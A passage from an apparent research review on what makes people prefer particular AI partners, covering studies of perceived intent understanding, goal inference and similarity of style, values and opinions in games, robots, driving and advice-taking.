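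Random guessing would match 50 per cent of the choices. Always naming the more popular agent of each pair would match about 70 per cent, if every pair had the same number of players. That figure is slightly too high, because it uses the same choices to determine which agent was more popular. Even so, the five measures from play seem to predict no better than knowing which two agents a player had met. The ratings clearly do better, so they contain information about the individual player's reaction as well as about the agent.

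Something besides the eight ratings affected the choice when targets were plentiful. The term for presentation order was 1.07, which means that a player who rated both bots equally would still pick the one that came first about three times in four. The researchers balanced the order, so no agent gained from this.

### Why the ratings went with the choice

Players' ratings of how well an AI understood them and how similarly it played to them both predicted which AI they chose, as expected if they chose for those reasons. Both ratings still predicted the choice when six others, including fun and competence, were held constant.

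Holding the other ratings constant may hide part of the effect of perceived understanding. If being understood makes a game easier, as one experiment with an AI able to infer intentions found, and people choose the easier partner, then the weight for ease includes some of the effect of understanding. The figures of 0.50 and 0.82 would then underestimate the total effect of perceived understanding.

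General liking could push the weights in the other direction by raising every rating of the preferred bot. Asking whether a bot was "fun to play with" is close to asking "which did you prefer?", so much of the 84 per cent may come from the overlap between the two questions.

This general liking for the bot, or halo, probably accounts for some of the weight on the two judgements, but these figures can't show how much. With plentiful targets, fun has a large weight and the two judgements keep theirs beside it. But a single answer on a seven-point scale is a rough measure of liking, so the other ratings could improve the prediction just by measuring the same liking again. However, "competent" has no clear weight at either density, so a rating doesn't predict the choice just because it is favourable to the bot.

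How the game goes may also affect both the ratings and the choice. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) gives a small example from chess played with an AI teammate. In 21 games, winners rated their alignment with the AI's moves at 3.29 on average, against 2.53 for those who lost or drew, on a scale where 3 was neutral. Winners also trusted the AI more, at 3.36 against 2.44. The sample is very small, with 13 winners and 8 others, and the difference in alignment ratings may arise because well-matched teams win more often. Still, losing probably affects how people judge a teammate's moves.

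In the target game, losing targets to the AI could both lower players' ratings of its understanding and put them off choosing it. Mayer and colleagues put the ratings in one model and the measures from play in another, so their results don't show whether perceived understanding of intent would predict the choice as strongly if steals were held constant. A model with both would help, and the data are public. If the rating no longer predicted the choice, that would favour stolen targets as the explanation, although players can only judge an AI's understanding from behaviour such as stealing. If the rating still predicted the choice, players must have been responding to something beyond the targets they lost.

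### Other studies of scarcity and difficulty

When targets are scarce, the player and the AI get in each other's way more, but the player has fewer options to weigh up. The density results therefore concern competition for resources and don't show what happens when a task becomes harder for the person. A test of difficulty would keep the number of targets fixed and, for example, make them move faster.

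Very few studies vary the number of targets and also ask people whether the AI understood them or worked as they did. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) put 288 people through four levels of workload with a machine partner. It recorded how much they missed, where they moved and how well they responded to a second task. These measures of performance don't show which partner people would choose, because a person can perform equally well with a partner they like and one they dislike.

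*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* addresses difficulty and trust more directly. Its participants received recommendations from an autonomous teammate in a simulation with easy and hard trials, and the researchers counted each accepted recommendation as a sign of trust. Participants accepted 1,688 recommendations and rejected, ignored or overrode 6,507. However, three quarters of the trials were hard, and the hard trials were unevenly spread across the types of teammate, so the researchers advise caution about any link between difficulty and trust. Mayer, in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, also varied the difficulty of decisions, using an AI that offered advice at different moments. Both systems mainly advise, so they are not AI partners in the full sense.

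*Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* describes an online game in which selfish actions pay the individual more but drain the team's shared resources. Teams whose members began with the same motives kept cooperating, while trust and cooperation fluctuated in the others. When the mismatch in motives lasted, even cooperative players ended up with low trust ratings. This suggests that similar aims matter when people can exhaust shared resources. But the players' own selfish choices caused the scarcity, so it is hard to say whether scarcity or poor cooperation damaged trust.

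*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, from March 2026, treats scarcity as a separate condition. AI agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource was scarce, a mixture of different AI models overloaded it more, and when it was abundant, overload fell almost to zero. So the effect of similarity on a group can depend on how scarce the resource is. The study had no human participants, and it measured overload rather than a person's opinion of a partner.

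The closest thing to a body of research on crowding uses versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup in a shared kitchen. Kitchens differ in how easily the cooks can pass each other and how much they depend on each other. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) randomly assigned people to an open kitchen, one with a hallway or one that forces the cooks to rely on each other, and asked about workload, trust and satisfaction after each game. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used teams of two and of three and collected ratings of fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. Neither study's ratings covered perceived understanding of intent or similarity of playing style.

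*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has the most relevant questions. Its 73 participants played in one of two kitchens with six kinds of AI, and rated whether each agent adapted to them and whether it frequently got in their way. "Adapted to me" is close to perceived understanding of intent, and having both ratings from the same people would let researchers distinguish an AI that understands what the player intends from one that only stays out of the way. However, comparing the two kitchens would not isolate the effect of crowding, because they differ in more than the amount of space.

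In the first experiment of *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 59 people played 45-second rounds with two AI cooks in five kitchens and said which they preferred. One cook had learned by playing with copies of itself, and the other had trained under varying rewards to cope with a wider range of partners. People scored higher with the second cook and preferred it in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where the cooks must depend on each other.

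McDonald and Gonzalez attribute that exception to the training rather than to an effect of the task on preference. They varied the rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating and delivering, but in Forced Coordination only one of the cooks can do any of these, so the AI got little practice with different partners there. Preference followed the score in all five kitchens, whereas in the target game the scores had no clear weight in the choice. One likely reason is that both cooks share a single score, so the AI cannot outscore the player or gain points at their expense.

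In the second experiment, 116 people earned a bonus for each dish. They played with one cook whose priorities they could set, one whose fixed priorities they could see and one whose priorities were hidden. They then chose a partner for a final round, so the choice had consequences. With scores held constant, they were most likely to choose the cook they could control. They also enjoyed a partner more when they thought it had followed its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings. That judgement resembles perceived intent understanding in the target game, where the player also declares an intention and sees whether the AI follows it.

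The settings people chose depended on the kitchen. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage either onions or deliveries and discourage the other, even where another setting would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner, and it would also be expected if people wanted to divide the work. In Forced Coordination, where the AI has to do all of those jobs, most people encouraged both.

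## Experiments that change how well the AI reads intentions

In the target game and in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchens, players could tell the AI what they wanted. Most AI partners will have to infer what a person wants from their actions. Researchers have tested whether this ability matters by giving people similar AIs with and without it. People clearly preferred a robot that anticipated their moves. In a kitchen game, the ability made players feel slightly better understood but did not raise their scores, and in a comparison of chatbots, people hardly noticed it.

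### A shared kitchen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people make burgers with an AI cook in a game based on *Overcooked*. The kitchen is a ring around a central counter, and its aisles are narrow enough for the cooks to block each other. Orders for three kinds of burger arrive with time limits. The burgers share ingredients, so a cook who sees the other pick up bread can't tell which order it is for. If nobody takes the beef off the heat in time, the pan catches fire. A correct burger earns 15 to 25 points, and a missed order or a wrong dish loses 10 points.

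The AI cook ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Each player played three games with a version that had a theory-of-mind module and three with a version without one. Players knew only that there were two kinds of agent, which they could tell apart by colour.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four communication conditions, in which both cooks, only the player, only the AI or neither could send messages. Players chose from 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for bread, and the AI wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Of the 80 people recruited at a university, 68 gave valid data, so each condition had only 16 to 18 players.

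### From past actions to a changed plan

The module works by asking the language model what the player seems to be doing and passing the answer to the part of the agent that plans:

1. The program records the state of the kitchen, both cooks' actions, their messages and the points they earn.
2. Every 75 time steps, the module sends this record to the language model, together with its previous conclusions about the player. The prompt asks which orders the player takes first, which jobs they prefer, whether they work on several orders at once and how the agent should adjust. The model replies in under 100 words of ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues call this reply the agent's belief.
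3. Every 25 time steps, the planner sends the model the recent record and the latest belief. The model returns a few lines of code, which can put one order ahead of the others or assign a job under some condition, such as putting out a fire if there is one.
4. A conventional program turns the job into movements, for example by finding the shortest way to the pan.

In one example, the belief was that the player handled the most urgent orders first and liked to prepare ingredients, especially bread. The prompt suggests that an agent can help such a player by serving more dishes. If a player keeps fetching bread, the AI might therefore start assembling and delivering the burgers.

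Without the module, the agent skips the second step. It still receives the record of the game, but nothing prompts the model to draw conclusions about the player from it. The experiment compares an agent that makes explicit inferences about its partner with one that has the same information but does not make them.

A game lasts 500 time steps, so the module can update its belief at most six times. That is often enough to detect a habit, but not to detect that the player has just decided to fetch a plate. Omit, by contrast, responds to every click. GPT-4o mini was also too slow to choose each move, so hand-written rules controlled the agent by default. The two versions probably played similarly for long stretches, which would make any effect on players smaller.

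Speed is less of a problem for newer agents. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes an agent that combines a fast, intuitive part with a slower part that reasons about its partner. The paper presents it as the first agent to collaborate autonomously with people in real time in a hard version of *Overcooked*. This is an advance in playing the game, but it does not show whether people feel better understood.

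### Feeling understood without scoring more

After each game, players rated several statements on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues report that players felt the agent understood them better when it had the module (d = 0.336, p below 0.001). If the module had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than one time in a thousand. Players also reported understanding the agent slightly better (d = 0.177).

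Team scores did not differ significantly. The table gives the average of each player's best score out of three games, along with two of the ratings. The first figure in each pair is for the agent with the module.

| Who could send messages | Best score, with / without | "I feel the agent understands me", with / without | "It is easy to score high", with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 165.0 / 163.8 | 3.94 / 3.75 | 3.56 / 3.81 |
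| Player only | 168.5 / 175.6 | 3.59 / 4.00 | 3.94 / 4.18 |
| AI only | 169.7 / 168.5 | 3.59 / 3.47 | 3.47 / 3.47 |
| Neither | 180.8 / 177.2 | 3.83 / 3.44 | 3.94 / 3.94 |

These averages fit the reported effects poorly. Zhang and colleagues write that players in every group felt better understood by the agent with the module, but where only the player could send messages, the average is 0.41 points lower with it. Across all 68 players, the average is about 0.08 points higher with the module, whereas a d of 0.336 would be about a third of a point, since most of the standard deviations are close to one. The two figures for the player-only group may be in the wrong order. This is only a guess, but swapping them would make the overall difference 0.28 points, much nearer the reported effect. The module seems to have made people feel somewhat better understood, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

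The evidence that the game felt easier is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues report that it did for the two groups that could send messages, drawing on written answers in which people linked an understandable agent to an easier task. But when the agent had the module, players in both groups agreed less that it was easy to score high. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people are drawn to an agent that understands them because it makes the task easier.

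The module may have helped a partner that could not adapt. When the agent played with a simple rule-based cook instead of a person, the team averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. This difference could be due to chance, since it is about 1.6 times its standard error and each version played only ten games, but Zhang and colleagues take it as proof that the module improves performance. If the gain is real, human players may have cancelled it out by adapting to whichever agent they had. The agent's share of the work was two percentage points higher with the module.

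### What people took as signs of understanding

When Zhang and colleagues asked players how they could tell that the agent understood them, the most common answer was how well it coordinated with them. Most players felt understood when the agent complemented their actions instead of repeating a job they were already doing.

Messages mattered less, largely because people had no time for them. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game and wrote that sending them added to their workload. Most who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them while cooking. Teams did worst when both sides could send messages and best when neither could.

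Still, messages had some influence. Players who did read the agent's messages said this helped them avoid jobs the agent had already taken on. Some players who sent requests said the agent with the module followed them. Others noticed that the agent's words and actions didn't match.

Zhang and colleagues found that people made sense of the agent in two ways. Some looked for regularities, such as whether one action always came right after another. Others looked for a division of labour and concluded, for example, that the agent was cooking beef because they themselves were chopping lettuce. Only the second group was judging whether the agent had taken them into account.

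### One answer to four questions

At the end, players said which of the two agents understood them better, which one they understood better, which one they worked better with and which one they preferred. The great majority named the same agent for all four questions.

This makes it almost impossible to estimate the separate effect of feeling understood. An estimate would require a fair number of players who felt better understood by one agent but preferred the other, and this experiment had hardly any. Feeling understood may have improved the whole collaboration and so determined the other three answers, or players may have settled on a favourite and named it in every answer.

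Many players also failed to identify which agent understood them better, although most said they could sense a difference between the two. This is compatible with the ratings, because a small average difference across about 400 games can be statistically clear even if few individuals could spot it. But the agent that players felt understood them was often the one without the module. The experiment shows at most that the module changed how understood people felt on average. It doesn't show that people preferred the agent because of the module, and Zhang and colleagues report no clear overall preference for the agent that had it.

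With suitable agents, players' ratings of understanding can vary separately from their ratings of style. In the target game, players rated Bottom-Feeder and Ignorant similarly for style but differently for understanding. A kitchen experiment could do something similar by comparing a cook that reads the player well but works clumsily with one that is quick and skilful but ignores the player.

### Robots that guess where a person is going

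A simpler kind of inference had a much larger effect. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, analysed results from 196 people who each worked with three virtual robots. The player and the robot had to visit five or six points on a screen as quickly as possible. Either could complete some points alone, but others needed both at once. The player clicked on a point to send an avatar there.

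All the robots began with the fastest division of the work, but they differed in when they revised it:

- The fixed robot kept to its plan unless the plan became impossible, for example because the player had already completed the robot's next point.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the player reached a point.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the player was still on the way.

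For half the participants, the predictive robot learned the player's choice directly from the click, much as Omit does. For the others, it had to infer the choice from the avatar's movement. It did so with Bayes' rule, updating the probability of each possible goal *g* after every step:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(latest step | g) × P(g | path before that step)

The robot assumes a player is more likely to take steps that bring them closer to their goal. Suppose points A and B are equally likely at first, and each of the player's next three steps is twice as likely for someone going to A as for someone going to B. The odds in favour of A become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. The robot then assumes the player is going to the most probable point and works out the best way to share the remaining points.

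The researchers made the avatar travel along a curve so that the robot would make mistakes. The robot had the wrong goal 27 per cent of the time on average, and 41 per cent of the time in the hardest layout.

People preferred the predictive robot to the reactive one, and the reactive one to the fixed one. Their preference for the predictive robot grew over the 45 trials. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot that read the click 1.44 points above the reactive robot, and the robot that inferred the goal 0.91 points above it. Both figures are averages across five sets of questions, one of which asked whether the robot had accurately perceived the player's goals.

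The target game did not show how people would react to an AI that sometimes guesses wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, errors reduced the inferring robot's advantage but did not eliminate it. People rated this robot 0.36 points below the one that read the click. They also chose it slightly less often during the experiment, though the evidence for that difference was weak, and the final rankings did not differ significantly.

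Timing seems to be an important cue. The reactive robot learned where the player was going only when the player arrived, while the robot that read the click learned it at the start of the journey. This difference in timing alone produced the largest difference in ratings. A partner that adapts late may appear not to understand, even if it has the right information.

Like Omit and Ignorant, the robots differed in how often they got in the player's way. The player and the robot competed for the same point 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 per cent with the reactive one, 8.6 per cent with the inferring one and 1.5 per cent with the one that read the click. Trials with the better robots also ended about half a second to a second sooner. People may have preferred these robots for those reasons and not because they felt understood.

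The ratings don't help separate these explanations. Anticipation raised the scores for perceptiveness, trust, fluency, capability and contribution by about the same amount. If people had specifically noticed that the robot knew their goals, perceptiveness would probably have risen most. Instead, people seem to have judged the better robot to be better in every respect, much as most players in the kitchen named one agent for everything.

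### Hints as intentions in a card game

In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so experienced players often use them to suggest an action as well as to state a fact, and the partner has to work out what the hint is for.

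*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) compared three AI players. Outer gives hints that carry information, whether or not they are useful at that moment. Intentional predicts what the person will do after each possible hint and picks the hint most likely to lead to the right move. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as suggestions about what it should do.

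Suppose the red stack has reached 1 and the person points out a single red card in the AI's hand. If no other red card is in view, the card has only a two in nine chance of being the red 2. Outer and Intentional won't play it, because they wait until they are certain. Full plays it, assuming the person had a reason for pointing it out.

Comparing Full with Intentional therefore tests whether people benefit from a partner that reads their intentions. Among 224 people playing their first game, those with Intentional scored significantly higher than those with Full. Across all 1,211 games, scores with the two partners did not differ significantly.

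In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) reanalysed games from this experiment and found a likely reason. Full's plays failed 15.4 per cent of the time, about half the rate expected from the literal content of the hints, which suggests that Full drew useful information from people's choice of hints. But Intentional and Outer almost never played a wrong card, and a third failed play ends the game, so reading intentions correctly most of the time was not clearly better than waiting for certainty.

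Full's effect on enjoyment was also weak. Among people who scored 13 to 18 points, 10 of 14 who had played with Full rated their enjoyment at least three out of five, compared with 7 of 33 who had played with Intentional. Eger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08 for this difference, which could easily be due to chance with groups this small. They found no other significant difference between the AIs within a score range.

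It mattered more that the AI considered how the person would interpret its hints. Fukushima and colleagues found that people's plays failed 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 14.4 per cent with Full. Plays also failed more often with Outer than with the other two when they compared the same people's games with different partners and allowed for how risky the plays were. An AI can therefore take a person's thinking into account by giving hints the person will understand, as well as by working out what the person intends.

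Eger and colleagues asked players how intentional, or goal-directed, the AI seemed, but not whether they felt understood. Players who rated it as more intentional also liked playing with it more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The correlation with how skilled the AI seemed was slightly higher, at 0.52, so there may be a halo effect here too.

A later Hanabi experiment by Liang and colleagues (2019) compared an AI that used implied meanings with one that chose hints by how much information they carried. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 41 per cent of people who played with the first AI thought their partner was human, compared with 24 per cent for the second. Implied meaning evidently made the AI seem more human, but people don't necessarily want to play again with an AI because it seems human.

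### A null result in conversation

The clearest null result comes from a study of chatbots rather than AI partners. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of improving theory of mind in two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods prompted the model to consider the user's perspective or anticipate what the user might need. The others trained the model further on theory-of-mind problems. All the methods improved the models' results on standard tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe.

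The researchers then asked 100 people to talk to the models about a problem such as a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, they ranked replies from the original model and the improved versions without knowing which was which. The conversation continued from the reply they ranked highest.

People had no consistent preference among the versions. The average ranks of the four GPT-4o versions ran from 2.43 to 2.56 (p = 0.52), close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The rankings of the five Llama versions showed no clear difference either (p = 0.94). The prompting methods had raised GPT-4o's scores in simulated counselling conversations, but only from 7.37 to 7.58. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may not notice improvements this small, and that they want different things from a chatbot.

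Both models in the 2026 study date from 2024. Stronger models might produce differences that people notice, or they might already infer what users want so well that an extra method adds even less. The study shows that a better result on a theory-of-mind test is not enough to make people notice a difference.

### Wrong guesses and unwanted help

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a wrong guess usually wasted only a short stretch of the robot's travel, because the robot reconsidered at every step. A wrong guess can do more damage when the partner changes the person's work, because someone has to undo the change. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem for a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to infer which ones they want. The helper gives little help if it waits too long, but it incurs a large penalty if it commits too early to the wrong goal. The best time to act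 therefore depends on both the helper's confidence and how much harm a mistake would do.

Reading too much into hints can also lower the score. When Eger and colleagues paired their Hanabi AIs with each other, Full averaged 6.9 points with Outer, while the more cautious Intentional averaged 13 with Outer. Outer sometimes gives hints at random, and Full acted on them as if they were suggestions. A new or careless human player might cause the same problem.

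Most of these experiments can't show whether an AI that infers intentions is better than no AI at all, because people never worked alone. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is better designed to answer this question. Each person built the same structure in the video game *Minecraft* once alone, once with each of two AI assistants and once with an expert human, in random order. The assistants could not see the plan and had to infer it from what the person built. People answered questions after each attempt and did not know how the assistants differed.

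An AI's help can be unwelcome even when it correctly guesses what a person wants. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared an AI that helps with presentations when asked, one that offers help before being asked and one that helps without asking first. People rated the last as the most anticipatory, at 5.62 on average, compared with 5.05 for the offer and 3.46 for help on request. As its title indicates, the paper is about how proactive help can feel threatening and backfire.

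An AI that offers help before acting leaves the decision with the person, but the offer takes time to read and answer. That delay matters little when someone is preparing slides, but it would be much harder to justify in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen game, where players barely had time to read a ten-word message.

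## Experiments that change how similar the AI is to the person

To learn whether people want an AI that resembles them, researchers have to vary the resemblance while keeping the AI about equally good at its job. They have tried this with driving styles, mistakes, values, opinions and personalities. Most of the systems advise people, chat with them or drive them, so few are AI partners in the full sense. Passengers liked a driving style they believed to be their own, even when it wasn't. Studies of personality have had conflicting results.

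### A car that drives like its passenger

Driving is the closest comparison to playing style, because two competent drivers can take the same route safely while keeping different distances from the car in front. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do.

Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In a later session they sat as passengers while an automated car repeated some of the same manoeuvres, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. The car drove in four styles: the student's own recorded driving, another student's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. Students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving, without knowing that one of the four was theirs. In pilot sessions some people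 had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's steering and brakes, so the researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery.

Basu and colleagues gave every style a defensiveness score, which averages measures such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance and the speed in turns. On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But the difference was clear in only two of the four test tasks, and in the lane-changing task students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

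Students' beliefs about the styles matched their preferences much better. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. But between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving, only somewhat better than the 75 per cent expected from guessing among four styles. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with how they actually drove. One student, riding in their own recorded style, said the car gave "a lot of room, more than I would have".

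Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. That may be right, but people could also believe a style is theirs because they like it. A student who finds a style comfortable and considers themselves a good driver may well conclude that the style is theirs. Basu and colleagues themselves expect users to think that a car with their preferred style drives like them. If the same happens in the target game, perceived style similarity is partly a result of liking the AI. Researchers could test whether the belief affects liking by telling half the passengers that a given style is theirs, whether or not it is, and checking whether they like it more than the other half do.

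The experiment is small, and the statistical tests treat several ratings from each student as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Passengers have also given up control, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were not in control preferred lower speeds. A player in the target game still steers their own square and may not want a more cautious partner.

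A recording of how someone drives is a poor guide to how they want a car to drive. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which users trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adjusting to their preferences. Those preferences may differ from how the users themselves drive.

The four-style design would transfer well to the target game. Researchers could record which targets a player goes for, build an agent with the same preferences, and pair the player with that agent and with one built from someone else's play. Both agents would need Omit's rule of giving way, since an agent that copied the player exactly would otherwise keep going for the same targets as the player. The closest test so far used Delay, which copied only the player's pace and lost to Omit.

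### Matching what a person cares about

Styles often differ because people weigh risks and drawbacks differently. Bhat and colleagues studied this in a mission where a person searches a series of sites that may contain threats. At each site, a robot recommends either going straight in or first calling an armoured robot, which protects the person but takes time. The robot only advises and the person decides, but the choice between caution and speed is much like one a player makes.

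In the simulated version of the mission, each party has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for safety, and gives the rest to speed:

cost = w × harm + (1 − w) × delay

Harm is 10 if the person meets a threat without armour, and delay is 10 if they use the armour. The simulated person gains trust when the recommendation turns out at least as good as the alternative, judged by their own weights, and loses trust otherwise.

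At an empty site the armour would only have wasted time, so anyone who cares about speed at all would rather have gone without it. At a site with a threat, the penalty is 10*w* for going in unprotected and 10(1 − *w*) for using the armour. For a person with a weight of 0.8, these penalties are 8 and 2, so the person wants the armour. For a robot with a weight of 0.3, they are 3 and 7, so the robot recommends going in without it. The two therefore disagree about sites with a threat but not about empty ones. This is probably why a mismatch in values reduced trust much more in simulations where 70 per cent of sites held a threat than in those where 30 per cent did.

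Shared values did not guarantee trust either. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The robot recommended armour because a threat was possible, but when threats were rare the site usually turned out to be empty, and the person judged the advice by the outcome.

Bhat and colleagues also built a robot that learns how much weight the person gives to safety, updating its estimate by Bayes' rule after each choice. If the person sends for the armour against its advice, for example, higher safety weights become more likely. In the simulation, this robot maintained trust whatever the person valued. This is unsurprising, since the simulated people were built to trust advice that suits their values.

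The better evidence comes from an experiment with real people on a high-risk mission. When neither robot began with a good estimate of the person's values, people trusted the learning robot more than one that did not adapt, and rated its performance higher. If a developer already knows roughly what most users want, matching each user individually may add much less.

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people each teamed up with five agents and placed more trust in those whose values they rated as more similar to their own. Trust and similarity were both measured by ratings, so a halo effect could account for part of this link. The experiment by Bhat and colleagues is less exposed to that problem because they changed how closely the robot actually matched the person.

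### Advice from machines that make human mistakes

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) held accuracy constant and varied only which cases a machine got wrong. They first had 305 people judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They then built machines that erred either on the cases people had found hard, on the easiest cases, or at random.

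Another 596 people each judged 50 cases with one of these machines. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the machine's advice and gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the machine had been right. For the other 25, they got no such feedback but earned or lost ten cents per case.

People rated the machine with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than the one with the opposite errors, although the two were equally accurate. Compared with the machine that erred at random, the human-like one scored clearly higher only for predictability, while the one with the opposite errors scored lower on all three ratings. The usefulness and accuracy ratings therefore seem to reflect a dislike of machines that fail at things most people find easy more than a liking for similar machines.

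People were also readier to change their minds for the human-like machine, but it gave them fewer occasions to do so:

| | Human-like errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine disagreed with the first answer | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
| Person switched after a disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Person switched to the machine's answer, out of all cases | 11% | 15% |

So the machine with the opposite errors had more influence overall. It also raised people's accuracy slightly more, though the evidence for that difference is borderline. People often ignored it even though it was usually right where they were wrong, so it could have helped far more.

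People were more willing to follow the human-like machine than the opposite machine, even when its advice was wrong. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' regression, people who disagreed with the human-like machine switched to its answer about 47 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. With the opposite machine, the figures were about 36 and 12 per cent. People probably rejected the opposite machine's wrong advice so often because it concerned easy cases, where they had good reason to be confident.

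The same point complicates the comparison of switching rates. When the human-like machine's answer differs from a person's, it is usually the answer most people would give, whereas the opposite machine's answer often differs from nearly everyone's. People may have switched more for the human-like machine because its advice was more plausible case by case, without ever seeing it as similar to them. Its errors also resembled those of people in general rather than those of the person using it, whereas players in the target game rated how similar the AI was to them personally.

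### Switching between agreement and correction

If people ignore an AI that contradicts them too often, the AI might do better to agree with them when they are confident and correct them when they are unsure. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) trained a model for each of these two jobs and a rule for switching between them.

Their account of how people use advice is simple. A person who is confident keeps their own answer whatever the AI recommends. A person who is unsure follows the AI with probability *r*, which equals the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. The accuracy of their final answers in the unsure cases is then

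r × a + (1 − r) × h

where *a* is the AI's accuracy in those cases and *h* is the person's.

Suppose the person is right half the time when unsure, and in those cases follows an AI as often as it agrees with their confident answers. With an AI that agrees with 50 per cent of the confident answers and is right in 80 per cent of the unsure cases, the person would be right in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65 per cent, of the unsure cases. With an AI that agrees with 90 per cent but is right in only 60 per cent, the result would be 59 per cent. An AI that agrees with 90 per cent and is right in 80 per cent would bring the person to 77 per cent.

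Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a single model can agree with people more only by correcting them less, so they use two. One is trained to predict people's answers, with most weight on cases where people are confident, and the other to predict the true answers, with most weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the program shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

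Tests of the method used pictures of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The simulated person alone was 65.1 per cent accurate.

| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
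| Switching, with the person's confidence known | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching by the models' own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Each model is mediocre alone because it is weak on the pictures the other was trained for. Switching between them uses each one mostly where it is strong, and this raised team accuracy by six points over the standard model.

However, Amin and colleagues simulated these decisions rather than testing them with live people. They estimated people's accuracy and confidence from a pilot study with 4,644 labels for 500 images, and based everything else on their own account of how people use advice. The results show what would happen if people used advice that way. Real users might also notice that the assistant seems to change its character from one case to the next, and trust it less.

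The agreeing model made the simulated person less accurate than they were alone, because they came to trust it on the easy pictures and then followed its wrong answers on the hard ones. With the switching AI, the person did ten points better than alone. They still did 7.5 points worse than the AI alone, because they never took its advice when they felt sure.

That last assumption, that confident people never listen, also tilts the design towards agreement. If it holds, correcting a confident mistake does no good and reduces people's trust in the AI, so the best policy is to go along with the mistake. People may be more open to advice than this. Those who worked with the opposite machine in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment still switched to its correct advice about a third of the time, often on cases that most people got wrong. The experiment did not measure their confidence, so it can't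 show whether confident people listen. But confident mistakes may be the ones most worth correcting when the person is a doctor or a judge.

### Shared opinions

A player can share someone's views on taxation and still get in their way, but shared opinions have the strongest evidence behind them.

In their experiment with AI assistants, Eder and colleagues first measured each participant's extroversion and opinion on a proposition, such as higher taxes for the rich. They then randomly assigned the participant to one of four versions of GPT-5, OpenAI's model from 2025. Each version was either extroverted or introverted, and argued either for or against the proposition. Participants rated the model after a discussion of three to five minutes.

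The more strongly people supported the proposition beforehand, the more they trusted the model that argued for it (r = 0.29) and the less they trusted the one that argued against it (r = −0.24). Their ratings of the models' competence followed the same pattern (r = 0.23 and −0.20). People also found a model that argued for their own view warmer and more satisfying.

These effects are modest but consistent, and because the side the model took was random, they can't be the result of agreeable people happening to get agreeable models. Arguing for a tax doesn't make a model more competent, though, so the higher competence ratings look like a halo effect.

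### Mirrored personalities

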